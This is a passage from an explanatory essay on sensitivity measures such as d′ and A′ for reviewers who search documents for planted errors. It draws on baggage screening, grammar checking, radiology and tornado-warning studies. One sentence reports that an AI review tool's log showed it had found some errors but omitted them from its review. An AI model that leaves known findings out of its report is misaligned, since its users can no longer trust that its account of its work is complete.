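Airport security is a closer parallel than most of Swets's examples, because experimenters there also hide known targets in otherwise harmless material. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, analysed a test in which 31 professional screeners judged 128 X-ray images of bags. Half of the images had a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item merged into them. For half the test the screeners worked as they would at a checkpoint, and for the other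 half they were told to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Ten screeners barely changed how often they rejected bags, so the researchers left them out of the comparison.

Among the remaining screeners, the stricter rule for passing bags lowered the threshold for raising an alarm. False alarms rose from 9% to 25% of harmless bags. The catch rate rose from 79% to 90% for items familiar from training, and from 58% to 71% for unfamiliar ones. Yet d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01 for the familiar items and from 1.63 to 1.27 for the unfamiliar ones. Taken at face value, the fall in d′ means that screeners became worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones when they took more care.

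Sterchi and colleagues had good reasons to reject that reading. Eye tracking showed that the screeners looked at the hidden items about as often under both instructions, so the change was in their decisions rather than in where they searched. The screeners also took longer over each bag, which should have helped them if it had any effect. d-sub-a, calculated with a slope of 0.6 as earlier baggage studies had suggested, did not change significantly for either kind of item.

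In a second experiment, Sterchi and colleagues estimated slopes directly from the confidence ratings of 122 screeners. The average was 0.54, which means that the evidence for dangerous bags was nearly twice as spread out as the evidence for harmless ones. They suggest that this is because some prohibited items are much easier to recognise than others, which is also true of planted errors. Sorting the items into familiar and unfamiliar did not make the spreads equal in the first experiment, where the median slope within each group was still only about 0.55. Calculating d′ separately for blatant and subtle planted errors may likewise narrow the spread without making it equal.

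Slopes for language models are harder to determine. Cacioli, whose study of temperature was discussed earlier, had three small open models answer 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures each. Only two of the three had been trained to follow instructions. The evidence on each trial was the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens in its answer, a rough measure of confidence. Cacioli sorted these values into 20 bands of equal width and treated each boundary between bands as a possible threshold for separating right answers from wrong ones.

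The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, ranging from 0.52 to 0.84, and was lowest for the two instruction-trained models. But there was already a sign of trouble, because Cacioli estimated the ratio of the two spreads in two ways, and in one case the results fell on opposite sides of 1. For the third model, on one set of questions at a temperature of 1, the slope of the graph was 0.78, while fitting the unequal-variance model directly gave a ratio of 1.17.

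Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, then reanalysed the answers and added a fourth model. The marking program had missed correct answers when they appeared inside longer sentences. In a sample that people checked, it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers. Cacioli fixed the marking and grouped the confidence values into eight bands with equal numbers of answers.

| Model (one question set, temperature 1) | First analysis | Reanalysis |
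|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-Base | 0.78 | 1.18 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct | not tested | 1.01 |

Most of the change seems to have come from the new bands, because an intermediate version with the old marking already had slopes of 0.86, 0.81 and 1.18 for the first three models. So it isn't true that language models always have slopes below 1. The models do still differ from one another, and their order stayed the same on a second set of questions.

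These figures can be applied to error finding only with care, because the models were producing answers, not reviewing somebody else's text, and the "signal" was a correct answer. If a reviewer's job were to flag wrong answers, the two distributions would swap roles and each slope would become its reciprocal, so Mistral's 0.78 would become 1.28. A model that used this kind of confidence to flag its own mistakes could therefore show the opposite distortion to the baggage screeners, with d′ falling as the threshold became stricter.

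### How much the assumption matters

The equal-spread assumption behind d′ is at least explicit, and it can be tested. If a reviewer works at two or more thresholds, anyone can plot the points on z axes and check the slope. Researchers used this method to find that the assumption fails for baggage screening. Normality is also a weaker requirement than it sounds. Swets points out that stretching or squeezing the scale of evidence leaves the ROC curve unchanged as long as the order of the items stays the same. The raw evidence can therefore have any shape, provided that some such rescaling would make both distributions normal and, for d′, equally spread.

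The size of the distortion is easy to work out for a given slope. When two reviewers are equally sensitive, the gap that appears between their d′ values is

(1 − slope) × difference in z(F)

If one reviewer flags 3% of sound units and another flags 4%, their z(F) values differ by 0.13. A slope of 0.8 then creates a false gap of 0.03 in d′, and a slope of 0.5 creates a false gap of 0.07. If both reviewers have the same false-alarm rate, the slope creates no false gap. The slope also doesn't affect the ranking when one reviewer catches more errors and raises fewer false alarms than the other.

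Collecting more data doesn't remove the distortion where it occurs. Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein, in *Stop using d′ and start using da*, put the average slope in memory experiments at 0.8, the same as in the worked example above. They simulated experiments in which two conditions differed only in threshold, and tested whether common measures, including d′, would wrongly show a difference in sensitivity. With enough participants and trials, the rate of false findings rose to 100%. Random error shrinks as a study grows, but the gap due to the slope doesn't, so in a large study it reliably produces a false finding.

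For baggage screening, Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating sensitivity with slopes of 1 and 0.5 and checking whether the conclusion holds for both. Which of A and B is better depends on the slope. If A became lenient enough to flag 12% of sound units, as B does, A would catch 83% of the planted errors with a slope of 1, 79% with a slope of 0.8 and 73% with a slope of 0.5, compared with B's 80%. The two reviewers would be equal at a slope of 0.83, which corresponds to the evidence for errors being 20% more spread out than the evidence for sound material.

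## A-prime and the claim to be assumption-free

A-prime, written A′, seems to avoid the problem of unequal spread. It uses the same two rates as d′, but Pollack and Norman derived it from the geometry of the ROC plot, without mentioning normal distributions or their spreads. Their paper, *A non-parametric analysis of recognition experiments* (1964), presented the method for tests of memory and perception. Many psychologists then used A′, believing that it made no assumptions about the evidence.

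### Where a curve through one point can run

A′ estimates the area under a reviewer's ROC curve. The area is 0.5 for a reviewer who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The area equals the probability that the reviewer would pick the flawed item from a pair with one flawed and one sound item. A single observed point limits the possible values of the area but doesn't determine it exactly.

Norman argues for the limits by considering what a reviewer could achieve by guessing. Reviewer A has a false-alarm rate of 0.03 and a catch rate of 0.60. If this reviewer tossed a coin for each flag and kept the flag only on heads, both rates would halve on average, to 0.015 and 0.30. Keeping a different share of the flags at random would move the reviewer to another point on the straight line between the observed point and the bottom left corner of the plot. Flagging some of the remaining units at random would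 move the reviewer along the line to the top right corner. A real change of threshold should work at least as well as guessing, so the ROC curve shouldn't fall below either line. The area under the two lines is (1 + H − F)/2, which is 0.785 for Reviewer A.

Extending both lines beyond the observed point gives an upper limit. If the curve entered the region at the top left, above both extended lines, the reviewer could add some guessing to performance there and do better than the observed point, so that point would not be on the curve. The curve may still pass through two triangles, one against the left edge of the plot and one against the top. For Reviewer A, their areas are 0.009 and 0.190.

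As Macmillan and Creelman (1996), in *Triangles in ROC space*, explain, Pollack and Norman simply added half of the two triangles to the area that was certain. For Reviewer A this gives 0.785 + 0.099 = 0.884. In 1971 another psychologist, Grier, published a formula that spares researchers the geometry. When H is at least as large as F,

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F))

Grier's formula made A′ popular. Macmillan and Creelman found that only two articles had cited Pollack and Norman's paper by the end of 1969, one of them by Pollack. Between 1970 and 1994, 290 articles cited Grier's paper, and 216 of those cited neither Pollack and Norman's paper nor the 1970 paper that introduced a matching measure of threshold. In a sample of 40 articles that cited at least one of the three papers, 28 applied the measures to data, and 25 of those justified the choice by calling the measures nonparametric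 or free of assumptions about distributions.

Pollack, Norman and Galanter, who invented the area measure, made a narrower claim. In *An efficient non-parametric analysis of recognition memory* (1964), they called it nonparametric because it made no specific assumption about the form of the curve. That is a fair description of the two limits, which need only the argument about guessing, but choosing one number between them takes a further assumption.

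### The average that A-prime was supposed to be

Smith (1995), in *Clarification of Sensitivity Measure A*, showed that A′ is not, as users generally thought, the average of the smallest and largest possible areas under a curve through the point.

But no curve can fill both triangles. The guessing argument requires a "proper" ROC curve, whose slope never increases from left to right. To fill the top triangle, Reviewer A's curve would have to continue past the observed point along the line from the bottom left corner, which has a slope of 20. The curve would then need a slope of at least 20 everywhere before the point, so it would have to follow the line all the way from the corner and leave the left triangle empty.

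To find the largest possible area under the curve, we draw a straight line through the observed point that cuts the smallest possible triangle off the top left corner of the plot. When F is at most 0.5 and H is at least 0.5, the triangle is smallest if the observed point is halfway along the cut. Its area is then 2F(1 − H), so the largest area under the curve is 1 − 2F(1 − H). For Reviewer A this is 0.976, whereas filling both triangles would have given 0.984.

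Smith proposed a new index that was meant to be the true average. Zhang and Mueller (2005), in *A Note on ROC Analysis and Non-Parametric Estimate of Sensitivity*, found an error in the calculations and published a corrected index, which they call simply A. Averaging the two limits gives

corrected index = 0.75 + (H − F)/4 − F(1 − H)

The last term changes outside that region of the plot. According to the code in MRC CBU's *Using R to compute A (aprime) and b diagnostics*, it becomes F/(4H) when H is below 0.5, and (1 − H)/(4(1 − F)) when F is above 0.5. The first version applies to reviewers who catch fewer than half of the planted errors, as many of the AI systems in the 2026 benchmarks did.

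The next table compares the two reviewers, again assuming that their document has 200 error-free units. The last row gives the area under the equal-variance normal ROC curve through each reviewer's point. This normal-model area is Φ(d′/√2), so it always ranks reviewers in the same order as d′.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (H) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 0.03 | 0.12 |
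| Smallest possible area | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Largest possible area | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Corrected index | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| A′ | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Normal-model area | 0.93 | 0.92 |

B's whole range of possible areas lies inside A's, so the data don't show which reviewer has the larger area without an assumption about the shape of the curves. The corrected index is the middle of the range, as people took A′ to be, but the middle is no more likely to be right than other values in the range.

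### Why A-prime puts Reviewer B first

Reviewer A was slightly ahead on d′, at 2.13 to 2.02, but Reviewer B leads on A′, at 0.91 to 0.88. Neither lead means much with 20 planted errors, and Reviewer A would overtake B on A′ by catching 14 errors instead of 12. But chance can't explain why the two indices disagree, because both are calculated from the same counts.

Macmillan and Creelman rewrote A′ in a form that shows the reason:

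A′ = 0.5 + 0.5 × balanced accuracy × (1 − 1/odds ratio)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the correct-rejection rate. The odds ratio is the odds of flagging a flawed unit, H/(1 − H), divided by the odds of flagging a sound one, F/(1 − F).

Reviewer A has a higher odds ratio than Reviewer B (48.5 against 29.3) but a lower balanced accuracy (0.785 against 0.84). Odds ratios this large hardly affect the ranking, because the last factor in the formula is already close to its maximum of 1 (0.98 for A and 0.97 for B). The ranking therefore depends on balanced accuracy. For reviewers who separate errors from sound material well, A′ is approximately a rescaled balanced accuracy.

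### Every index implies a curve

Two reviewers with the same A′ are supposed to be equally sensitive and differ only in threshold, which means that their points lie on the same ROC curve. We can trace that curve by finding every pair of hit and false-alarm rates that produces the shared A′. Swets set out this principle for accuracy measures in general in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy* (1986), and Macmillan and Creelman later applied it to the measures called nonparametric. Rhodes, Cowan and colleagues likewise note in *Interaction effects on common measures of sensitivity* (2018) that each measure predicts a different relation between hits and false alarms.

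At Reviewer B's false-alarm rate of 12%, Reviewer A would catch 83% of the errors if d′ stayed constant, but only 74% if A′ did. Reviewer B actually catches 80%, and so is worse than Reviewer A by d′ but better by A′.

The curves differ more when reviewers are strict. If Reviewer A flagged only one sound unit in a thousand, the catch rate would fall to 17% on the d′ curve but only to 54% on the A′ curve. The A′ curve meets the left edge of the plot at about 54%, which implies that Reviewer A could stop making false claims and still catch more than half of the errors. Some planted errors may be that obvious, such as percentages that add up to more than 100, but the 54% comes from the formula rather than from a measurement.

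A curve implies something about how the evidence is distributed. Macmillan and Creelman found that when A′ is low, its curve is close to the one for two logistic distributions, which are bell-shaped like normal ones but have heavier tails. When A′ is high, its curve approaches the one for two rectangular distributions, in which all values within a fixed range are equally likely and no others occur. The A′ curve is always symmetric, like the equal-variance d′ curve, so switching from d′ to A′ doesn't remove the assumption of equal spread.

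Macmillan and Creelman compare the inventors of such measures to a baseball pitcher who develops a curve ball without knowing the aerodynamics that govern its flight. They regard the logistic part of the result as fairly good news, since measured ROC curves often look roughly logistic. They know of no similar evidence for the rectangular part, which matters most when reviewers perform well.

If the normal model is right, A′ changes with the threshold. The following table shows this for a reviewer whose d′ is always 2 and whose true ROC area is therefore 0.92.

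| Threshold (c) | H | F | A′ | Corrected index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Both indices fall as the reviewer becomes stricter, even when the reviewer's ability to detect errors stays the same. Correcting Smith's error doesn't prevent this, because the corrected index also assumes a particular ROC curve. Reviewer A's threshold is 0.81 and B's is 0.17, so under the normal model this difference in strictness is enough to explain B's higher A′.

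### Why people still choose it

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) observe in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that researchers turn to measures like A′ when they doubt the assumptions behind d′ or can't calculate it. Unlike d′, A′ needs no correction when a reviewer catches every error. When H is 1, the formula reduces to 1 − F/4, so a reviewer who also flags 12% of sound units scores 0.97. Pallier recommends A′ for this reason in *Re: Dprime and false alarm rates*, a message to a mailing list on hearing research, and argues against discarding participants with extreme rates.

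A′ is undefined for a reviewer who flags nothing, because H and F are both 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. Researchers can set the score to 0.5, the value for every other point where H equals F. When F is 0 and H isn't, A′ reduces to 0.75 + H/4, which is generous to cautious reviewers who comment freely. A reviewer who reports one genuine error out of 20 and flags nothing else scores 0.76, about the same as one who catches 42% of the errors and flags 12% of sound units.

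A′ also gives the same score to a reviewer who catches 2 out of 2 errors and one who catches 40 out of 40, although the first result is much weaker evidence that the reviewer catches every error. Corrected d′ at least gives the two reviewers different scores.

The other attraction of A′ is that it might be more robust than d′, meaning less inaccurate when its assumptions fail. Pallier cites a 1993 paper in which Donaldson suggested this and calculated each index's error as a percentage of the true value. d′ was more accurate when the two distributions of evidence had equal spreads, and A′ was more accurate in most cases when they didn't. Since unequal spreads are common, this looked like a good reason to prefer A′.

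### A wider test of d-prime and A-prime

In 2006 three psychologists re-examined Donaldson's conclusion across a larger range of conditions. They compared A′ with d′ and with the normal-model area, calculated from a single point. They set the true catch rate and the true false-alarm rate to 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and then 0.99, keeping every combination better than chance. They combined these rates with five slopes, from 0.6 to 1.5, and seven sample sizes, from 8 to 512 trials with a target and the same number without.

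With N trials of each kind, the numbers of hits and false alarms can each range from 0 to N, which makes (N + 1)² possible results. The psychologists didn't need random simulations, because they could work out the probability of each result and the value each index would take, using the log-linear correction for d′ and the normal-model area. From these they calculated each index's average error and its standard error, which measures how much the index would vary between repeated experiments.

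When the spreads were equal, d′ and the normal-model area were too low on average. The error could be large with 16 trials of each kind, especially if the catch rate was 0.99 or the false-alarm rate was 0.01, but it was minimal with 256. A′ was sometimes too high or too low, and more trials didn't make it more accurate. A large sample brings the observed rates close to the true ones, but A′ is still based on a curve through them that is different from the true one.

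The psychologists also found a flaw in Donaldson's comparison. In one extreme case with 16 trials of each kind, d′ was off by about 50% and A′ by only about 10%. These percentages aren't comparable, because d′ has no upper limit while A′ normally lies between 0.5 and 1. Suppose the true d′ is 2 and a study estimates it as 3, an error of 50%. Under the normal model, those values correspond to ROC areas of 0.92 and 0.98, so the same estimate has an error of only 7% when expressed as an area.

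It is fairer to compare A′ with the normal-model area, which is on the same scale. With equal spreads, neither was clearly more accurate at 16 trials, but the normal-model area was more accurate in larger samples, particularly for extreme rates. It also tended to vary less between repeated experiments, although this depended on the rates. With a slope of 0.6, neither index was clearly better. Each was closer to the true value for some combinations of rates, and the normal-model area was closer over a slightly larger part of the plot.

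The earlier example of errors that vary in difficulty helps explain this mixed result. In that example the slope is 0.8 and the true ROC area is 0.83 at every threshold.

| Threshold (t) | H | F | Normal-model area | A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

A′ does better in the last two rows, but only because two biases roughly cancel. The unequal spread makes a strict reviewer look too good, and the shape of the A′ curve has the opposite effect. If errors vary less than sound material, the two biases add up instead. For example, with a standard deviation of 0.8 for errors and everything else unchanged, the true area is 0.88, but at a threshold of 2 the normal-model area is 0.83 and A′ is 0.79.

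So A′ could be the better index for strict reviewers when the slope is below 1, as it may well be for planted errors. A′ may even have ranked A and B correctly, since B ranks higher under the normal model when the slope is below 0.83. But a researcher would have to know the slope to rely on this, and could then use d-sub-a instead.

Even with more data, unequal spreads still caused errors in all three indices. With a slope of 0.6 and 256 trials of each kind, the normal-model area was often off by more than 10%. The psychologists concluded that researchers with only one point should prefer the normal-model area, and that there was little statistical reason to choose A′. They preferred that researchers collect enough points to measure the curve.

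Failing that, they suggest encouraging people to use a neutral threshold, but admit that this can be hard to arrange. It would be very hard with free comments. Even if d′ is the right measure, Reviewer A would have to make about 29 false claims instead of 6 to reach a neutral threshold.

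## What free comments leave uncounted

The scores for Reviewers A and B so far rely on a guess that their document contains 200 error-free units. A yes/no experiment doesn't need this guess, because the experimenter chooses the error-free items, shows them one at a time and gets an answer to each. A free review produces only a list of comments, which violates at least five of the assumptions behind d′ and A′.

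| A yes/no analysis assumes that | In a free review |
|---|---|
| the experimenter knows how many sound items there were | sound passages that drew no comment have no natural count |
| the reviewer judged every item | the reviewer may never have examined some passages |
| each answer is independent of the others | many claims come from one reading of one document |
| all reviewers judged the same items | reviewers divide the document into pieces of different sizes |
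| every answer is right or wrong | some claims are matters of opinion |

The missing count does the most damage, because without it there is no false-alarm rate to put into either formula.

### Choosing a denominator for A and B

A made 6 false claims and B made 24. F is each count divided by the number of error-free units, so every score for A and B depends on that number.

| Error-free units | F, A | F, B | d′, A | d′, B | A′, A | A′, B |
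|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.150 | 0.600 | 1.29 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.060 | 0.240 | 1.81 | 1.55 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 200 | 0.030 | 0.120 | 2.13 | 2.02 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 500 | 0.012 | 0.048 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 2,000 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 3.00 | 3.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

With 40 units, reviewer A has a much higher d′ than reviewer B. Their d′ values are equal at about 500 units, and B's is higher at 2,000. On A′, B overtakes A at about 118 units. Anyone who counts between 118 and 500 units can therefore rank either reviewer first by choosing d′ or A′.

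The lead changes because the distance between the two false-alarm rates on the z scale shrinks as the rates get smaller, even though B's rate is always four times A's. The distance is 1.29 with 40 units, 0.71 with 200 and 0.49 with 2,000. B's higher catch rate gives it an advantage of 0.59 on the same scale, however many units there are, so A leads only when the distance is larger than 0.59, as it is with 40 and 200 units.

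The distance keeps shrinking towards zero. For any two reviewers who each made at least one false claim, dividing the document finely enough will therefore rank the one with the higher catch rate first. A′ behaves similarly because it approaches 0.75 + H/4 as F approaches zero. When the count is very large, both indices rank reviewers by catch rate alone, the measure they were meant to improve on.

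The unit counted changes d′ itself as well as the ranking. A's d′ more than doubles between the top and bottom rows, although A's review is the same in every row. A d′ of 3 from a study that counts words therefore can't be compared with a d′ of 1.3 from a study that counts paragraphs.

Researchers who build grammar checkers ran into this problem when they tried to count places where a writer had made no mistake. Chodorow, Dickinson and colleagues, in *Problems in Evaluating Grammatical Error Detection Systems*, give the example "He is fond beer", which is missing "of". A checker that looks for missing prepositions should insert one after "fond" and nowhere else. Leaving the other positions alone counts as four correct decisions if the scorer includes places where no preposition could go, and as none if the scorer excludes them.

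Counting positions that a checker could never get wrong makes it look better than it is. In one invented example, a checker flags 12 of 40 errors and 18 of 60 sound positions. Both rates are 30%, so it does no better than guessing. Adding 100 positions that it could never get wrong raises its accuracy from 54% to 77% and its d′ from 0 to 0.69. Precision, recall and F1 don't change, because none of them uses the number of correct rejections.

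Radiology researchers often avoid the problem by counting false marks per image instead of per healthy location. The equivalent counts for A and B are 6 and 24 false claims per document, which are valid but can't be used in the formula for d′.

### Sentences, lines and proof steps

Suppose A and B read a short paper with 40 sound paragraphs. Those paragraphs might contain 200 sentences, 500 clauses, and 2,000 numbers, symbols and phrases that could each be wrong. Four of the table's five rows could then reasonably describe the same paper.

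Sentences vary in how many errors they could contain, though they may seem the natural unit because reviewers tend to quote a sentence when they complain. A sentence that reports four statistics could make at least four false claims, while one that thanks the funders could make hardly any. Lines of code are easy to count automatically, but many are blank or hold a single bracket. The number of steps in a proof depends on the author's habits. One mathematician writes "clearly" where another writes out three steps, and a version for a computer proof checker may have hundreds.

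Some errors don't belong to any one unit. If a figure in the abstract differs from the same figure in the results, each sentence may look fine alone, and the error is in the pair. A document with 200 sentences has 19,900 pairs of sentences. Deletions, which Litvak used to make planted errors harder, are even harder to count, because the flawed unit is a missing sentence and the sound units would be all the places where nothing is missing.

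In principle, the unit to count is each time a reviewer considered whether something was wrong, because that is a trial in signal detection theory. Reviewers do not record these occasions, and two people reading the same page will have different numbers of them.

Coarse units cause a different distortion by hiding disagreements. In *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017) used whole-body scans of 84 children, in which two radiologists had each reported every lesion they saw. Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.92 when the researchers asked only whether each radiologist had found anything in a child, 0.84 when they divided the body into nine regions, and 0.82 with 95 regions. Two radiologists who report different lesions in the same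 region count as agreeing, so larger regions make agreement look better. Similarly, a reviewer who makes three false claims about one sound paragraph has raised one false alarm if the unit is the paragraph, but perhaps three if it is the sentence.

As the units get smaller and more numerous, kappa approaches a limit, while d′ keeps rising. Carpentier and colleagues showed that if the number of possible lesion sites is unlimited, kappa equals 2d/(b + c + 2d), where d is the number of lesions that both radiologists reported, and b and c are the numbers that each reported alone. This formula, which has the same form as F1, gives 0.820 for the children's scans, almost the same as with 95 regions.

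### Passages that the reviewer never examined

In a yes/no trial, a miss means that the reviewer considered the item and the evidence fell short of their threshold for reporting an error. In a free review, a miss may also mean that the reviewer skipped the page. In that case, the reviewer needs more time or a reminder, and lowering the threshold won't help.

Skipping also distorts d′. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0.5 who reads a whole document would catch 69% of its errors and flag 7% of its sound units. If this reviewer stops halfway and the errors are spread evenly, the rates for the whole document fall to 35% and 3%. These rates give a d′ of 1.44 and a c of 1.11, so the reviewer appears less perceptive and stricter, although neither their sensitivity nor their threshold has changed. The distortion is worse for a more lenient reviewer. With a c of −1, the same half-finished review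 gives a d′ of only 0.65, because no threshold can bring the catch rate above 50%.

Studies of code review suggest that a defect's position can greatly affect whether reviewers find it, at least for some defects. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people reviewed code with two unrelated defects in two different files, and the researchers switched the order of the files in half of the conditions. The order made no difference for one defect. For the other, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last. For example, if 60% of people found it in the first file, about 35% would find it in the last. The researchers also looked at 219,476 proposed code changes on GitHub and found that files near the top of the list drew more comments than files further down.

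This could be because reviewers run out of time or patience, but tired reviewers may also read the last file and notice less in it. Position also doesn't explain most missed bugs. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) examined files that developers had to change again in the next round of edits. The share of these files with bugs rose only from 56.7% for those listed first to 61.5% for those listed thirtieth, so reviewers had evidently missed bugs even in the files they saw first.

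Distinguishing the kinds of miss requires a record of what the reviewer did. Eye tracking provided that record for the baggage screeners, and ProReviewer's log showed that it had found some errors but left them out of its review. For A and B, we have only the finished comments, so we can't tell which of A's eight misses were on pages that A skimmed.

### One complaint or three

Reviewers also differ in how they divide their criticisms into comments. One may write "the statistics in section 3 are unreliable" where another would list three faulty tests. Suppose B's 24 false claims are eight complaints, each split into three comments. If B had written eight broader comments instead, and the scorers had counted each as one false claim, B's d′ with 200 units would be 2.59 instead of 2.02. B would then score well above A's 2.13 without having changed any belief about the paper.

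Catches have the same problem. A broad comment about section 3 might count as catching every planted error in the section, or as catching none because it identifies none of them. Chodorow and colleagues show the same ambiguity in one short sentence, "The book in my class inspire me", where changing either "book" or "inspire" would fix the grammar. A scorer who works word by word may count one error or two, and a checker that flags only one of the words may or may not get full credit.

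Comments from one reading also influence one another. A reviewer who misunderstands a definition on page 2 may make five false claims as a result. Corrections can depend on one another too. In another example from Chodorow and colleagues, a learner writes "we go in the school". If a teacher changes "in" to "to", the teacher should also remove "the", but if "in" stays, removing "the" makes the sentence worse.

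Dependence of this kind makes a study less informative than its size suggests. If each document contains m errors, and the correlation between a reviewer's results on two errors in the same document is ρ, the variance of the catch rate grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five errors in each of four papers and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the 20 errors carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. Carpentier and colleagues faced the same issue with several lesions in one patient, and estimated their margin of error with a bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data. A bootstrap for reviews should resample whole documents. That doesn't help with A and B, who read only one document between them.

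The threshold may also drift during a reading. A reviewer who has found two blatant errors has good reason to distrust the rest of the paper and start complaining more readily. The final counts then mix strict and lenient judgments and, as with pooling across people, give a lower d′ than either set would alone.

### Claims without a right answer

Scorers can check whether percentages add up to 100, but they have no comparable way to check whether a sample is "too small to support the conclusion" or whether a paper "should engage more with earlier work". Competent referees disagree about such judgments, and scorers can't resolve the disagreement by consulting the document or the list of planted errors.

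Annotators disagree on narrower questions too. Chodorow and colleagues describe an experiment in which two trained annotators filled in prepositions removed from well-formed English sentences and chose the same one only 75% of the time. When the same two people marked errors in learners' writing, a grammar checker's precision varied by as much as 10% depending on whose marks the researchers treated as correct.

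One remedy is to weight each flag by the share of judges who agree with it. If 80% of judges consider something an error and the reviewer flags it, the reviewer gets 0.8 of a catch and 0.2 of a false claim. A divided panel then doesn't have to settle on one answer, and Chodorow and colleagues recommend the method for errors that people can't judge reliably. But it measures agreement with the panel, so a reviewer who spots a real flaw that most judges overlook would be marked down. Planted-error studies exist largely because people overlook flaws.

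A few doubtful cases can change a close result. If the scorers set aside six of B's 24 false claims as matters of opinion, B's d′ with 200 units would rise to 2.18, slightly above A's.

### When the count does not matter

Some comparisons come out the same way whatever the number of sound units. Suppose Reviewer C catches 15 of the 20 planted errors in the same document and makes 4 false claims. C catches more errors than A and makes fewer false claims than A's 6. Dividing both reviewers' false claims by the same number of sound units always gives C the lower false-alarm rate. Since d′ rises with H and falls with F, C must have the higher d′. C also has the higher A′, provided that both reviewers do better than chance. F1 depends only on catches, misses and false claims, so C's F1 is higher too.

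A reviewer who catches more planted errors and makes fewer false claims on the same documents therefore ranks higher on all three indices. The rule still holds if the reviewers tie on one count. It does not depend on whether the right unit is a sentence or a paragraph, and it does not assume normal distributions. It does not rank A and B, because each is ahead on one count.

The rule does require somebody to judge which claims are false. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 caught more errors in fewer comments with high reasoning effort than without. This would satisfy the rule if every comment that matched no planted error were false, but many may have been correct criticisms of the original papers. A smaller share of false comments isn't enough either, since the number of false comments may still be larger. The scorers must also split and merge comments in the same way for both reviewers.

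Even when one reviewer beats another on both hit rate and false-alarm rate, the result applies only to the thresholds they happened to use. ROC curves are roughly straight lines on z axes, so two reviewers' curves must cross somewhere if their slopes differ, as the slopes in Swets's collection did. Suppose that one reviewer catches 70% of errors and flags 5% of sound units, while another catches 65% and flags 10%. If the first reviewer's slope is 1 and the second's is 0.5, and both become so strict that they flag only one sound unit in a thousand, the first will catch 18% of the errors and the second 30%. An editor who wants almost no false claims would then do better with the second reviewer. A single set of comments can't reveal a crossing like this unless it includes further information, such as confidence ratings attached to the claims.

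### How tornado forecasters filled the gap

Tornado warning records have a similar gap. The US National Weather Service knows which tornadoes it warned people about, which it missed, and which warnings were false alarms, but not how many times its forecasters rightly decided against a warning. In *Tornado warning performance in the past and future* (2004), Harold Brooks, a meteorologist at a US government laboratory, assumed a value for the missing number so that he could apply signal detection theory to the warnings.

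Brooks left out the countless easy cases, such as calm days, and assumed that tornadoes made up one tenth of the situations in which forecasters had a real decision to make. Under that assumption, for every tornado there were nine occasions when a warning would have been wrong. Brooks also assumed normal distributions with equal spread. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, extended the analysis to 2016 and called the one-tenth figure arbitrary. They thought it unlikely to be as low as 0.05 or as high as 0.2, because Brooks had fitted curves to periods of several years.

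The value of d′ depends on the assumed share of tornadoes among all cases. In 2011, forecasters gave advance warning of 70% of tornadoes, and about three quarters of warnings in that period were false alarms. If each successful warning covers one tornado, for every 100 tornadoes there would be 70 hits and 210 false alarms. A share of 0.1 implies 900 non-tornadoes, so F is 0.23 and d′ is 1.25, within the range of 1 to 1.35 that Brooks and Correia give for those years. A share of 0.05 would raise d′ to 1.75, and a share of 0.2 would lower it to 0.46.

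With the share fixed at one tenth, the analysis separates changes in d′ from changes in the forecasters' threshold for issuing warnings. In the early 1990s d′ rose, probably because of a new radar network. Starting in 2012, the proportion of tornadoes with an advance warning fell from about two thirds to a half. False alarms also fell, while d′ stayed about the same. Brooks and Correia conclude that forecasters had raised their threshold after public calls for fewer false alarms, which followed the tornadoes of 2011.

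Two findings that don't depend on the assumed share support their conclusion about 2012. The critical success index, which is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, also stayed about the same. Warnings of severe thunderstorms, where forecasters had not come under the same pressure, changed little or not at all in 2012.

Glahn (2005), of the National Weather Service, objected that Brooks had given no criterion for telling difficult cases from easy ones. Forecasters decide both whether a situation deserves serious thought and whether to issue a warning. If better science turned some difficult cases into easy ones over the years, the share of tornadoes among the difficult cases would have changed, and this could look like a change in the warning threshold in Brooks's analysis. Brooks (2020) acknowledges part of this problem in *The Relationship Between ROC, Performance, and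 the Quality-Decision Threshold Diagrams*. Leaving out more of the easy cases raises the share of tornadoes among the cases that remain, which lowers d′.

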